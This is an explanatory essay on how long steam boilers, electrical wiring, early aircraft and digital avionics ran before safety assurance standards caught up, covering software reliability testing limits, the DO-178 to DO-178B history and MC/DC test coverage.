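# How long past technologies ran before safety assurance standards caught up

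## How the gap between first use and assurance standards is measured

Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its use. In most mature industries, a written standard sets out the evidence required, but new technologies seldom start with one. Companies put computers into aircraft, factories, medical devices and cars before those industries had agreed how to show that the computers were safe, and agreement sometimes came much later.

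The length of the gap is disputed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which criticises AI safety research from the standpoint of older safety engineering, puts the wait for settled safety norms and standards at "many decades" in many cases. Checking such a claim against historical dates requires first deciding which events mark the start and end of the gap.

### What assurance consists of

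According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, all safety certification has three parts: claims about safety, evidence about the system, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. For example, an aircraft maker that fits an automatic system to detect and smother fires in the cargo hold has to show that the system works, what happens when it breaks, and that it brings no new hazard. The evidence may concern the product, such as test results, or the way engineers built it, such as their qualifications, their reviews, and the coding rules they followed.

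Industries assure safety in two main ways. In some, the maker writes a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In others, the maker follows a standard that lists the required tests, reviews and documents. Rushby regards a standard as a generic safety case with the argument missing, because committee members debate what evidence to require but publish only the requirements. Standards draw on a lot of accumulated experience and set a reliable minimum, but they change slowly. A safety case can fit an unusual system much better, but it depends heavily on the people who write it. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

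### Standards, laws, guidance and company practice

The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* defines a standard as a document from a recognised body, meant for common and repeated use, with which compliance is voluntary. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a technical regulation, though people often use "standard" and "regulation" interchangeably.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes its guidance documents as its current thinking on a topic. These documents generally don't bind the agency or the public, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. *Standards and how they support the design of safe products*, from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, counts a company's own rules as standards, alongside sector, national and international ones. These in-house rules can be as strict as a committee's,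 but they bind only the company that wrote them, and outsiders often have no way to check them.

Voluntary standards can be binding in practice. Legislation may "call up" a standard, as HSENI explains, and give it legal force. BSI, the British standards body, describes a softer mechanism in *what you need to know about standards and the law*. This is the presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a maker who follows the standard has met the legal requirement. A harmonised standard is a European standard that has this effect in EU law once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. Even without a citation, an inspector deciding whether a toy is "safe" will probably use the toy standard, because the law may contain only the general duty. The date of legislation is therefore often the wrong end point for measuring the gap, since a voluntary standard that regulators accept,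 or that an industry generally applies, can set the requirement in practice years earlier.

### Why software broke the older methods

Engineers had ways of assuring control equipment long before computers, but they lacked a way to assure software. The reason lies in a distinction between two kinds of failure. *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), from the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, explains this distinction. It was written while the main international standard on the subject was still a draft.

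Suppose a controller is meant to open a valve and let in cooling water when the temperature in a tank passes a set limit. If the valve stays shut because the contacts of a relay have worn out, that is a random hardware failure, which comes from wear or physical breakdown. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but records from thousands of relays give a failure rate. Now suppose instead that the programmer stored the temperature in a space too small for large numbers, so that any reading above 255 degrees turns into a low one. The valve stays shut every time the tank gets that hot, in every copy of the controller, even new ones. This is a systematic failure, which comes from an error in specification, design or use and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A wrong limit in the specification would also cause a systematic failure, even if the programmer made no mistake.

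Both random and systematic failures matter for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. But classical reliability figures, such as mean time between failures, usually cover only random failures. Software has no parts that wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

Treating a program as a sealed box, running it for long enough and counting the failures is difficult when a use demands very high reliability. Aviation authorities use a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour as a yardstick for failures that would destroy an aircraft. In Rushby's derivation of this figure, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 such conditions, and each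 must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate figures of this order by testing. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With n copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰/n hours, which is over 1.1 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies. A sound estimate would require far more than one observed failure.

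Showing reliability through failure-free testing is no easier. If a system's mean time to failure is m hours, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−t/m). For 99% confidence, that chance must fall to 1%, which happens at t ≈ 4.6m. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore gives about 46,000 failure-free hours as the testing needed to support a claimed mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. Supporting a claim of a billion hours would take more than 500,000 years.

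There are two obvious ways around this, but neither works well. The first is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as its makers remove errors. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the makers would have to find and remove 23 errors to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. The trend would also have to hold far beyond what anyone had measured.

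The second is redundancy, which works well for hardware. For software, three separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood's explanation is that people tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder for everyone. Redundant versions are still somewhat more reliable than one, but measuring the improvement in a given case would require the same impossible test.

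Littlewood dislikes the word "systematic" for software failures because it suggests that probability doesn't apply to them. The fault is deterministic, but the input that triggers it arrives unpredictably, so failures still come at uncertain times. Modest reliability targets can also be tested. Engineers ran about 46,000 failure-free demands on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, enough for 99% confidence in no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them, so standards are unlikely to require it.

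Industries had no widely accepted measurement, so they wrote down how to build the software. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes this assurance as resting on procedures and standards for design, implementation and maintenance. The draft international standard it discusses also had four integrity levels, which set how rigorous assurance must be according to the harm a failure could do. Littlewood objects that good practice is surely necessary for very reliable software, but no evidence shows that it is sufficient. I think this also partly explains the delay in writing such standards, because a committee that cannot measure reliability by testing has to wait for enough experience to agree on what good practice is.

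### Four dates and two lags

In a hypothetical example, theatres begin buying computer-controlled lifts in 1980 to raise scenery and actors onto the stage. 1980 is the year of first use, when a technology first enters ordinary commercial service in a sector. A mechanical brake catches the platform if the software fails, so a software error mostly costs money. In 1990 a manufacturer leaves out the brake and relies on the software alone. This is first safety-role use, the year the technology's failure could first directly injure people, with no independent backup relied on.

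In 1994 an inspectorate publishes advice on checking such controllers. This counts as "first guidance", meaning the first published document on how a sector should assure the technology. Theatres and makers find the advice helpful but somewhat vague. The "full standard" comes in 2000. This term means the first sector-wide document with graded, checkable requirements that regulators accept or industry generally applies.

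The guidance lag is the time from first use to first guidance, here 14 years. The standard lag is the time from first use to the full standard, here 20 years. Counting from first use in a safety role gives quite different lags for the same lift.

| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (1994) | Years to full standard (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1980) | 14 | 20 |
| First safety-role use (1990) | 4 | 10 |

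Choosing an earlier start date doubles the wait for a full lift standard, from 10 years to 20. If the end date also varies, the gap ranges from 4 to 20 years, so a critic of the lift industry could accurately quote 20 years and its trade association 4.

Measuring from first use is practical because product launches leave records, while backups tend to disappear gradually and without announcement. However, it can overstate how long people were exposed. The stage lift has a 20-year lag, but nobody's life depended on the software for the first ten years. The date of first use in a safety role is therefore worth knowing where it can be established. Subtracting one calendar year from another can also give a lag that is wrong by almost a year in either direction.

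### Lag, delay and the dilemma of control

These lags run from a technology's use to the rules for it, but sometimes a technology has to wait for regulators before it can be used. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* uses "regulatory lag" for the gap between a technology becoming feasible and regulators reacting to it, and "regulatory delay" for the time a feasible technology waits for permission. A new drug that works but awaits approval is an example of delay. The notes treat software as a case of lag because it was mostly unregulated. They cover laws and government action, however, while the guidance lag and standard lag measure something narrower.

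Critics of early rules argue that rigid requirements slow down useful products and favour incumbents by raising barriers to new companies, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that itself argues for international AI standards. Rushby, who thinks well of aviation's standards, also grants that standards can obstruct innovation in both design and methods of assurance. A short lag therefore doesn't prove a good outcome, since a standard written in the first year of a technology might fix the wrong practice in place.

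Legal scholars use a broader term for the mismatch, the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. Its introduction describes regulations that reflect a technology at one moment while the technology continues to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the conditions a rule assumes may no longer exist by the time the rule arrives. If so, counting the years until a standard appears misses part of the problem, because the standard can still address an outdated version of the technology.

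David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, gave the classic explanation in 1980 for why societies don't simply act earlier. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. Later, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Part of the difficulty is political, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

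Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma and ignore these remedies. They also find in Collingridge's work the idea that knowledge of a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes, even before anyone knows much about the technology at hand. Forecasters call this a reference class, meaning the set of past cases they use to estimate how a new case will turn out.

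### Two traps in the counting

A reference class made up only of published standards leaves out technologies that never got one, because their gaps have no end date. Suppose five devices come into use in the same year. Three get standards after 10, 12 and 14 years, and two still have none after 25. The average for the first three is 12 years. Including the other two at their minimum of 25 years each raises the average to at least 17.2. The 2013 notes have this problem, since two of their three estimates are only lower bounds. Anyone who looks for case studies by starting from well-known standards will underestimate the typical gap.

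The end date can also mislead, because a published standard may not be applied. Rushby distinguishes the content of aviation's software guidelines from their application, and credits the good safety record partly to factors outside the guidelines, namely a small number of experienced companies, aircraft makers who watch their suppliers closely, and reviewers who follow the development work from inside. An industry without these could adopt the same document and get much less from it. Counting only full standards that regulators accept, or that industry generally applies, excludes documents nobody uses, but it doesn't measure how carefully companies follow the rest.

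## Steam boilers, electrical wiring and early aircraft

Boilers, wiring and early aircraft contained no software, and engineers could test them fairly directly. A boiler inspector can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working level and see whether it holds. If standards come late mainly because technologies are hard to measure, these three should have had them early. In the United States, wiring and aircraft did get standards within 20 years, but factory boilers went about 110 years without them.

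| US technology | First use | First guidance | Full standard | Guidance lag (years) | Standard lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1836 | 1852 | 29 | 45 |
| Factory boilers (high pressure) | about 1805 | 1888 | 1915 | about 80 | about 110 |
| Electric light wiring | 1879 | 1881 | 1897 | 2 | 18 |
| Aircraft | 1914 | 1925 | 1926 | 11 | 12 |

All four could kill from their first day in service, so first use was also first safety-role use.

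### Steamboats

Robert Fulton opened the first lasting commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807, and boats soon ran on the Mississippi too. The western boats mostly used crude high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel but little capital or skill. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several states followed, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, each law covered only travel within its own state and had almost no effect.

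The federal government began with research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the Institute's team ran careful experiments between 1831 and 1836, and even blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen explodes, and it made suggestions about water gauges and the quality of iron. This was the first guidance, but few people on the rivers saw it, because the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long abstracts.

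Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required boiler inspections twice a year, but the inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The 1852 law put inspectors on the government payroll. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and had inspectors test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and iron plates stamped by quality. Only the 1852 law counts as a full standard, because the 1838 law gave no criteria for failing a boiler.

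*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a study of how federal safety regulation began, attributes the slow progress to opposition from owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about Congress's power to interfere with private property. By 1852 some of the opposition had faded, and western owners wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it.

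Steamboats are a rare case with good figures from before and after a safety standard. Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates for the western rivers average 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29, 2.3 in 1833–37, 0.8 in 1848–52 and 0.2 in 1853–57. Their regressions show a clear effect for the 1852 law and none for the 1838 law, so most of the improvement since the 1820s came before any effective law. Had the earlier trend continued, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have been nearly three times what it was. Langlois and colleagues concede that something other than the law may have changed at the same time. Just before 1852, for example, owners adopted pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened.

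*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia article, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the higher figure probably includes deaths on other waters or from other kinds of disaster.

Deadly boiler explosions continued after the 1852 law. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people, according to HSB's company history, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*.

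### Factory boilers and the insurers

Oliver Evans and a few others were using high-pressure engines on land in the first years of the nineteenth century, but the federal laws covered only boats. In 1869 Scientific American complained in *Boiler Explosions* that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that states barely supervised those on land.

Private inspection filled some of the gap. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, steam users in Manchester formed an inspection association in 1855, after a disastrous explosion the year before. It offered no insurance, but a British company combined inspection with insurance in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Its founders thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and guarantee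 that the inspection was good.

The guarantee matters because an insurer loses money when its inspector misses a crack, whereas the inspectors of 1838 earned $5 whether or not the boiler held. In Hartford's early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid about $40 a year, so one total loss equaled 100 years of its premiums. Fitch, writing around 1916, put inspection at about half of premium income. At that rate, inspecting the plant would cost $20 a year, and the inspections would pay for themselves in avoided claims if they lowered the yearly chance of a total loss by half a percentage point.

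Boiler explosions were rare. *Steam*, a handbook on boilers, lists 198 recorded explosions in 1887, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number of boilers in service by 1890 at about 100,000. That is roughly one explosion a year for every 500 boilers, or a 0.4% chance per year for a plant with two. The figures come from different years and many explosions went unrecorded, but they suggest that customers who bought boiler insurance were mainly paying for inspection, with the insurance as a warranty. In the decade to 1915, inspectors reported about 1.7 million defects, of which some 184,000 were dangerous.

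Insurers only had an incentive to prevent losses that their policies covered. Early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings, and later ones added the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. Railway locomotives, which exploded often, were mostly uninsured.

In 1888 the company's practices became the written "Hartford Standards", which the boiler makers' association later adopted, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. They are the first guidance for factory boilers in the table, but they had no legal force and did not apply to uninsured owners. Typical boiler pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Explosions killed 259 people in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, and the number of explosions stayed about the same through the decade.

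In March 1905 the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its newer boiler for maintenance and relied on an old one, which exploded. The four-storey building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Scientific American's *The Causes of Boiler Explosions* reports that by 1912 Ohio and several cities had copied the rules and other states were considering doing so.

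Manufacturers selling across the country now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. In 1911 Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed a single code. According to ASME, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the code committee. The society published the code in 1915, although it is called the 1914 edition. Its 114 pages set out rules for designing, building and inspecting boilers. States adopted the code into law one by one, and in December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it uniformly.

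Comparable counts of explosions for the years just after 1915 are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the code reduced them. The National Board counted 2,087 "incidents" in 1996, but its definition includes failures much less serious than an explosion. The code's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Boiler makers had already moved from wrought iron to steel, and from overlapping seams, which could hide cracks, to butted ones. Electric motors were also starting to replace steam in factories.

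### Electric wiring

Insurers were the first to respond to the risks of electric light. Cleveland lit its Public Square with electric lamps in April 1879, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year, at least 23 electrical fires had occurred in New England, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. Arc lamps, which make light by passing current across a gap between carbon rods, could drop sparks and burning fragments. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co blamed these rival lamps for prejudicing the insurers.

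The insurers had adopted five rules on 19 October 1881, which are reproduced in the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. Wires had to carry 50% more than the calculated load, stay a set distance apart and have two coats of "some approved material". Arc lamps needed glass globes to catch sparks. Anyone who wanted electric light had to submit a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of its capacity. In 1882, a committee of engineers produced Britain's first wiring rules, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians' *Rules and Regulations*.

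A national code took another 16 years in the United States, mostly because too many groups were writing rules. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, held in March 1896, describe an earlier attempt. In 1890 the electric light companies and the insurers formed a joint bureau and drafted a code. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the electrical companies lost their say in later changes. The insurers issued their own national code in 1893. The electrical companies disliked both being excluded and having the rules change. The president of their association complained at the conference of being told to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules, and wanted the rules to be more permanent.

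The conference brought together insurers, architects, fire engineers and companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse, and led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. The 1881 rules had called for spare capacity, but the new code included a table of the current each size of wire could carry. A rubber-covered number 10 copper wire, for example, could carry 24 amperes. Indoor wiring had separate rules for voltages below 300, from 300 to 3,000, and above 3,000. An inspector could check all of these requirements. By April 1901, 125 city governments were enforcing the code.

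The insurers also helped pay for a laboratory. In 1892 they had considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of new wiring ran through buildings of plaster and jute. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), Merrill then opened a testing bureau above a fire patrol station in 1894, with money from insurers and some equipment makers. The bureau became UL.

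The financial case for testing was much clearer than it had been for boilers. In 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The electrical fires recorded in 1890 had cost about $10,300 each, so preventing one such fire would pay for over 250 tests. Insurers also couldn't set a sensible premium for a hazard they didn't understand. But a single company that paid for tests would have helped its competitors as much as itself, which is a good reason to share the cost through an association.

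From 1906, UL put labels on products that met its standards and sent inspectors to the factories that made them. In 1917 it separated financially from the insurers and relied on fees from manufacturers, who paid whether or not their products passed. About half passed. The early laboratory's sponsors cared about fire, so it overlooked other hazards. In its first official test, it found asbestos paper fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. According to UL's history, its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, long before people understood the harm caused by inhaling the fibres.

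Fire statistics can't show how well the code worked. One insurance journal counted 121 electrical fires in 1890 and 750 in 1900, but electricity use had grown enormously. The journal's count was also far from complete, since the insurers' bureau listed 2,650 for the year to April 1900.

### Aircraft

The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, which is often used as the starting point for measuring the aircraft lag. The lag is 12 years if counted from the start of ordinary commercial service in 1914, when the first scheduled passenger airline began a short-lived service across Tampa Bay in Florida. Britain was quicker, with its first daily international service starting in August 1919 and Parliament passing an Air Navigation Act in 1920. The Soviet Union issued national flying rules in 1921.

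In the United States, anyone could build an aircraft and sell rides in it unless a state prohibited it. In October 1922, an aviation association called for nationwide rules in a statement quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* (1922). The association attributed most accidents to incompetent pilots and unsafe machines. Massachusetts already licensed flyers, which the association said had produced good results, but many states did not. The association added that nobody wanted to reduce the accident rate more than people in the industry.

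The aviation industry supported federal regulation largely for commercial reasons. FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, an official history, reports that businesses interested in air transport pushed for federal safety standards because they feared that unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots would bring disaster. Careful operators had no easy way to show passengers that they were different from careless ones. Boiler owners could point to an insurer's inspection, but early airlines could not even get liability insurance, according to the Coolidge Foundation. A federal certificate could give passengers some reassurance. Companies also stood to gain from more than the safety rules, because U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) directed the Secretary of Commerce to "foster air commerce" and to encourage airports, airways and navigation aids.

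The Coolidge Foundation describes the aviation lobby as disunited and its manufacturers as suspicious of one another, while defenders of states' rights opposed federal control. In December 1925 the trade magazine now called Aviation Week (1925) warned manufacturers and operators about the effects of strict regulation. The industry and the government's Bureau of Standards had produced a voluntary safety code that year, which is the first guidance in the table.

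President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation in September 1925 and sent its report to Congress with his full support. He signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, gives much of the credit for the act to Coolidge's political skill. The act provided for pilot licences, accident investigations and airworthiness certificates. Aircraft software would have to fit into this system half a century later. Detailed regulations took effect on 31 December 1926. According to FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*, the first federal pilot licence followed on 6 April 1927. MacCracken, the official in charge, had offered it to Orville Wright, who no longer flew and declined.

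## Digital avionics from the late 1970s to DO-178C

Under the certification system that began with the 1926 Act, an airliner couldn't carry passengers in the United States until the government had accepted its design. When aircraft makers started to rely on software, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore needed a way to judge it before the aircraft entered service. The first aviation software guidelines appeared within about five years of the first digital autopilots, but making them precise enough to check compliance took roughly another ten years.

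### Which computers could cause a crash

Navigation computers came first. *Inertial Navigation System and Equipment Designs for Commercial Aviation* describes a unit for Pan Am's Boeing 707s that computed the aircraft's position digitally in flight. By about 1970 Pan Am was flying Boeing 747s with three inertial navigation units each. A wrong position could endanger an aircraft, but crews could compare the units and usually had time to notice a discrepancy.

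Digital autopilots followed in the late 1970s, according to *Life-Critical Digital Flight Control Systems* (McWha, Boeing, 1990). An autopilot moves the controls, so an error can become dangerous much faster. However, US rules required that pilots be able to disconnect it quickly, and that a malfunction not cause a hazardous deviation if they reacted within a reasonable time. The pilots were the independent backup, so this was first use but not yet first safety-role use.

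That backup is weaker close to the ground. The DC-9 Super 80 entered passenger service with Swissair in October 1980, according to Airways. *Advanced Digital Avionics of the DC‐9 Super 80* (Armstrong and McDonnell, 1980) lists Category IIIa automatic landing among the aircraft's digital features. Category IIIa is meant for fog so thick that pilots may see the runway only seconds before touchdown, which leaves little time to correct an error. The aircraft carried a spare flight guidance computer, but a spare that runs the same program will have the same software errors. The earliest plausible date for digital avionics in a safety role is therefore 1980.

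The Boeing 757 and 767 went further in 1982. *757/767 Flight Management System* (Peal, 1980) describes guidance, control and display equipment that worked as one digital system and could land the aircraft and steer it along the runway. The industry had written the specifications for this equipment over the previous five years, with limited operating experience.

Software's clearest safety role began with the Airbus A320 in 1988. Flight International dates digital fly-by-wire control to that year, although Concorde had used an analogue version. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so pilots can't disconnect the software and fly by hand in the old sense. The A320 kept mechanical links to the rudder and pitch trim, but the FAA gave no credit for them in certification.

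### Why guidance came early

The FAA started work on the problem before most of these aircraft existed. *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (Hitt, Webb and colleagues, 1983), an FAA handbook, reports that the agency and NASA began planning joint research in summer 1975. In April 1976 they held a workshop with industry because they expected digital systems to spread. There, the FAA said it wanted to avoid certification delays, excessive costs to industry and any harm to safety. *Methods for the Verification and Validation of Digital Flight Control Systems* (Larsen, 1980) describes the resulting programme, which tested assurance methods on a representative digital flight control system.

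The older methods were designed for systems that each came in their own box. The FAA's *Engineering and Development Program Plan* (1983) explains that certification followed separate engineering disciplines, whereas the new systems exchanged data over shared connections and depended on one another. Software was also easy to change, so a maintenance engineer could alter a program years later and introduce a function that nobody had intended or certified.

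A US rule already required that any failure condition preventing "continued safe flight and landing" be "extremely improbable", and the applicant had to show this by analysis and, where necessary, by tests. The rule applied to software as much as to hydraulics. An aircraft maker with a digital autopilot therefore had to show the FAA that it complied, but neither side knew what evidence would be enough.

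Both sides had a strong reason to settle the matter. A factory owner in 1880 could light a boiler without anyone's permission, so the lack of a boiler code cost the owner nothing until something exploded. An aircraft maker in 1980 needed certification first, and stood to lose sales for every month the FAA spent deciding how to assess a computer. Certification had shifted much of the burden of missing guidance from passengers to manufacturers.

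RTCA, a non-profit body that advises the FAA, set up a committee on airborne software in May 1980. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had a document ready by October but held it back so that the two could write common guidelines. In October 1981, *FAA Certification Criteria for Critical and Essential Digital Systems* (Treacy, 1981) set out the FAA's main concerns and a method of winning approval based on the RTCA committee's proposal. No software-related crash had prompted the guidelines, which RTCA published as DO-178 in January 1982, 20 months after setting up the committee. The FAA recognised them in an advisory circular that year.

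### From DO-178 to DO-178B

DO-178 gave makers and authorities little more than a common vocabulary. Boeing's Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, calls it a set of best practices. It sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential categories. Applicants were expected to meet its intent, but it contained no specific objectives, and they couldn't tell which documents the authorities would want to see. RTCA began revising it in early 1983, only a year after publication.

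The revision, DO-178A, came out in 1985 with much stricter requirements for the development process and its records. By then, many companies with little software experience were making avionics. According to Elliott, whole projects failed because applicants and authorities understood the document differently, and authorities in different regions applied it in different ways. The testing rules left room for such differences. In a NASA tutorial, Hayhurst (2001) cites a later RTCA clarification that DO-178A required tests based on a program's structure but did not define which kind was acceptable or how much testing each class of software needed.

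In 1989 the FAA asked for another revision, because software technology had changed quickly and the disagreements over interpretation persisted. RTCA told its new committee to write criteria that would "support objective compliance demonstration". DO-178B, a complete rewrite, was published in December 1992. Its tables list each objective and the classes of software to which it applies, so an applicant and an assessor can work through the same list. It also covers matters that DO-178A left out, such as reused software and the tools programmers use.

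DO-178 is the first guidance in this sector, and DO-178B is the first version that clearly qualifies as a full standard. DO-178A arguably qualifies too, because it was graded and authorities around the world used it, but companies and regulators often disagreed about what satisfied it. Counting it as the full standard would reduce every figure in the last column of the table below by seven years.

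| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (1982) | Years to full standard (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation computers (about 1970) | about 12 | about 22 |
| Digital autopilots (late 1970s) | 3–5 | 13–15 |
| Automatic landing on the DC-9 Super 80 (1980) | 2 | 12 |
| Fly-by-wire on the A320 (1988) | guidance came 6 years earlier | 4 |

The digital autopilot is the best starting point for software that controls flight. The A320 row is unusual because the guidance was already in its second version when the riskiest use began. Passengers depended briefly on software written before any guidance existed, and for rather longer on software that companies had assured using a vague document.

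### What DO-178B requires

The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, and approves software only as part of them. The aircraft maker works out what would happen if each function stopped, malfunctioned or acted when it shouldn't. The software then gets a level from A to E according to the worst effect it could have. For example, Elliott puts a fuel system that could starve the engines at Level A, and a database of navigation aids whose loss forces a change of route at Level D.

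DO-178B describes 66 objectives. The table combines Rushby's count of those that apply at each level with Hayhurst's account of how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. The tolerable failure rates come from separate guidance on aircraft systems.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | The separate effect of every condition |
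| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | – | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives mostly specify what a company must achieve and leave the method open. Many concern traceability, which means that an assessor can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can follow the code back to the requirement. For example, if a fuel pump is required to stop when a tank is full, an assessor can find the lines that stop the pump and the test that simulates a full tank. If the assessor also finds lines that restart the pump after ten minutes, and no requirement covers this, the company has to justify the behaviour or remove it. A machine-learned program has no such line-by-line link, which is one reason aviation bodies are writing separate standards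 for machine learning.

Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking, and more objectives require it at higher levels. The FAA delegates much of its own oversight to engineers whom it approves but the companies employ. Rushby admits that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but argues that these engineers may know a system better than any outsider could, and that delegation makes many more people available to do the work.

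### Testing a decision

The most demanding test objective at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that software must sound a warning if cabin pressure is low or a door is unlocked. Three tests are enough to cover the decision "A or B", where A stands for low pressure and B for an unlocked door.

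| Test | A: pressure low | B: door unlocked | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | warning |
| 2 | no | yes | warning |
| 3 | no | no | silence |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the pressure, and the result changes, so pressure has an effect of its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the door. At Level B, tests 1 and 3 would be enough because they produce both outcomes, but a program that ignored the door would pass them. Test 2 catches that mistake, and test 1 would catch an "and" typed instead of an "or".

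Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough than MC/DC, but it soon becomes impractical. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst reports that in the logic of five pieces of Level A equipment from 1995, about four in five expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

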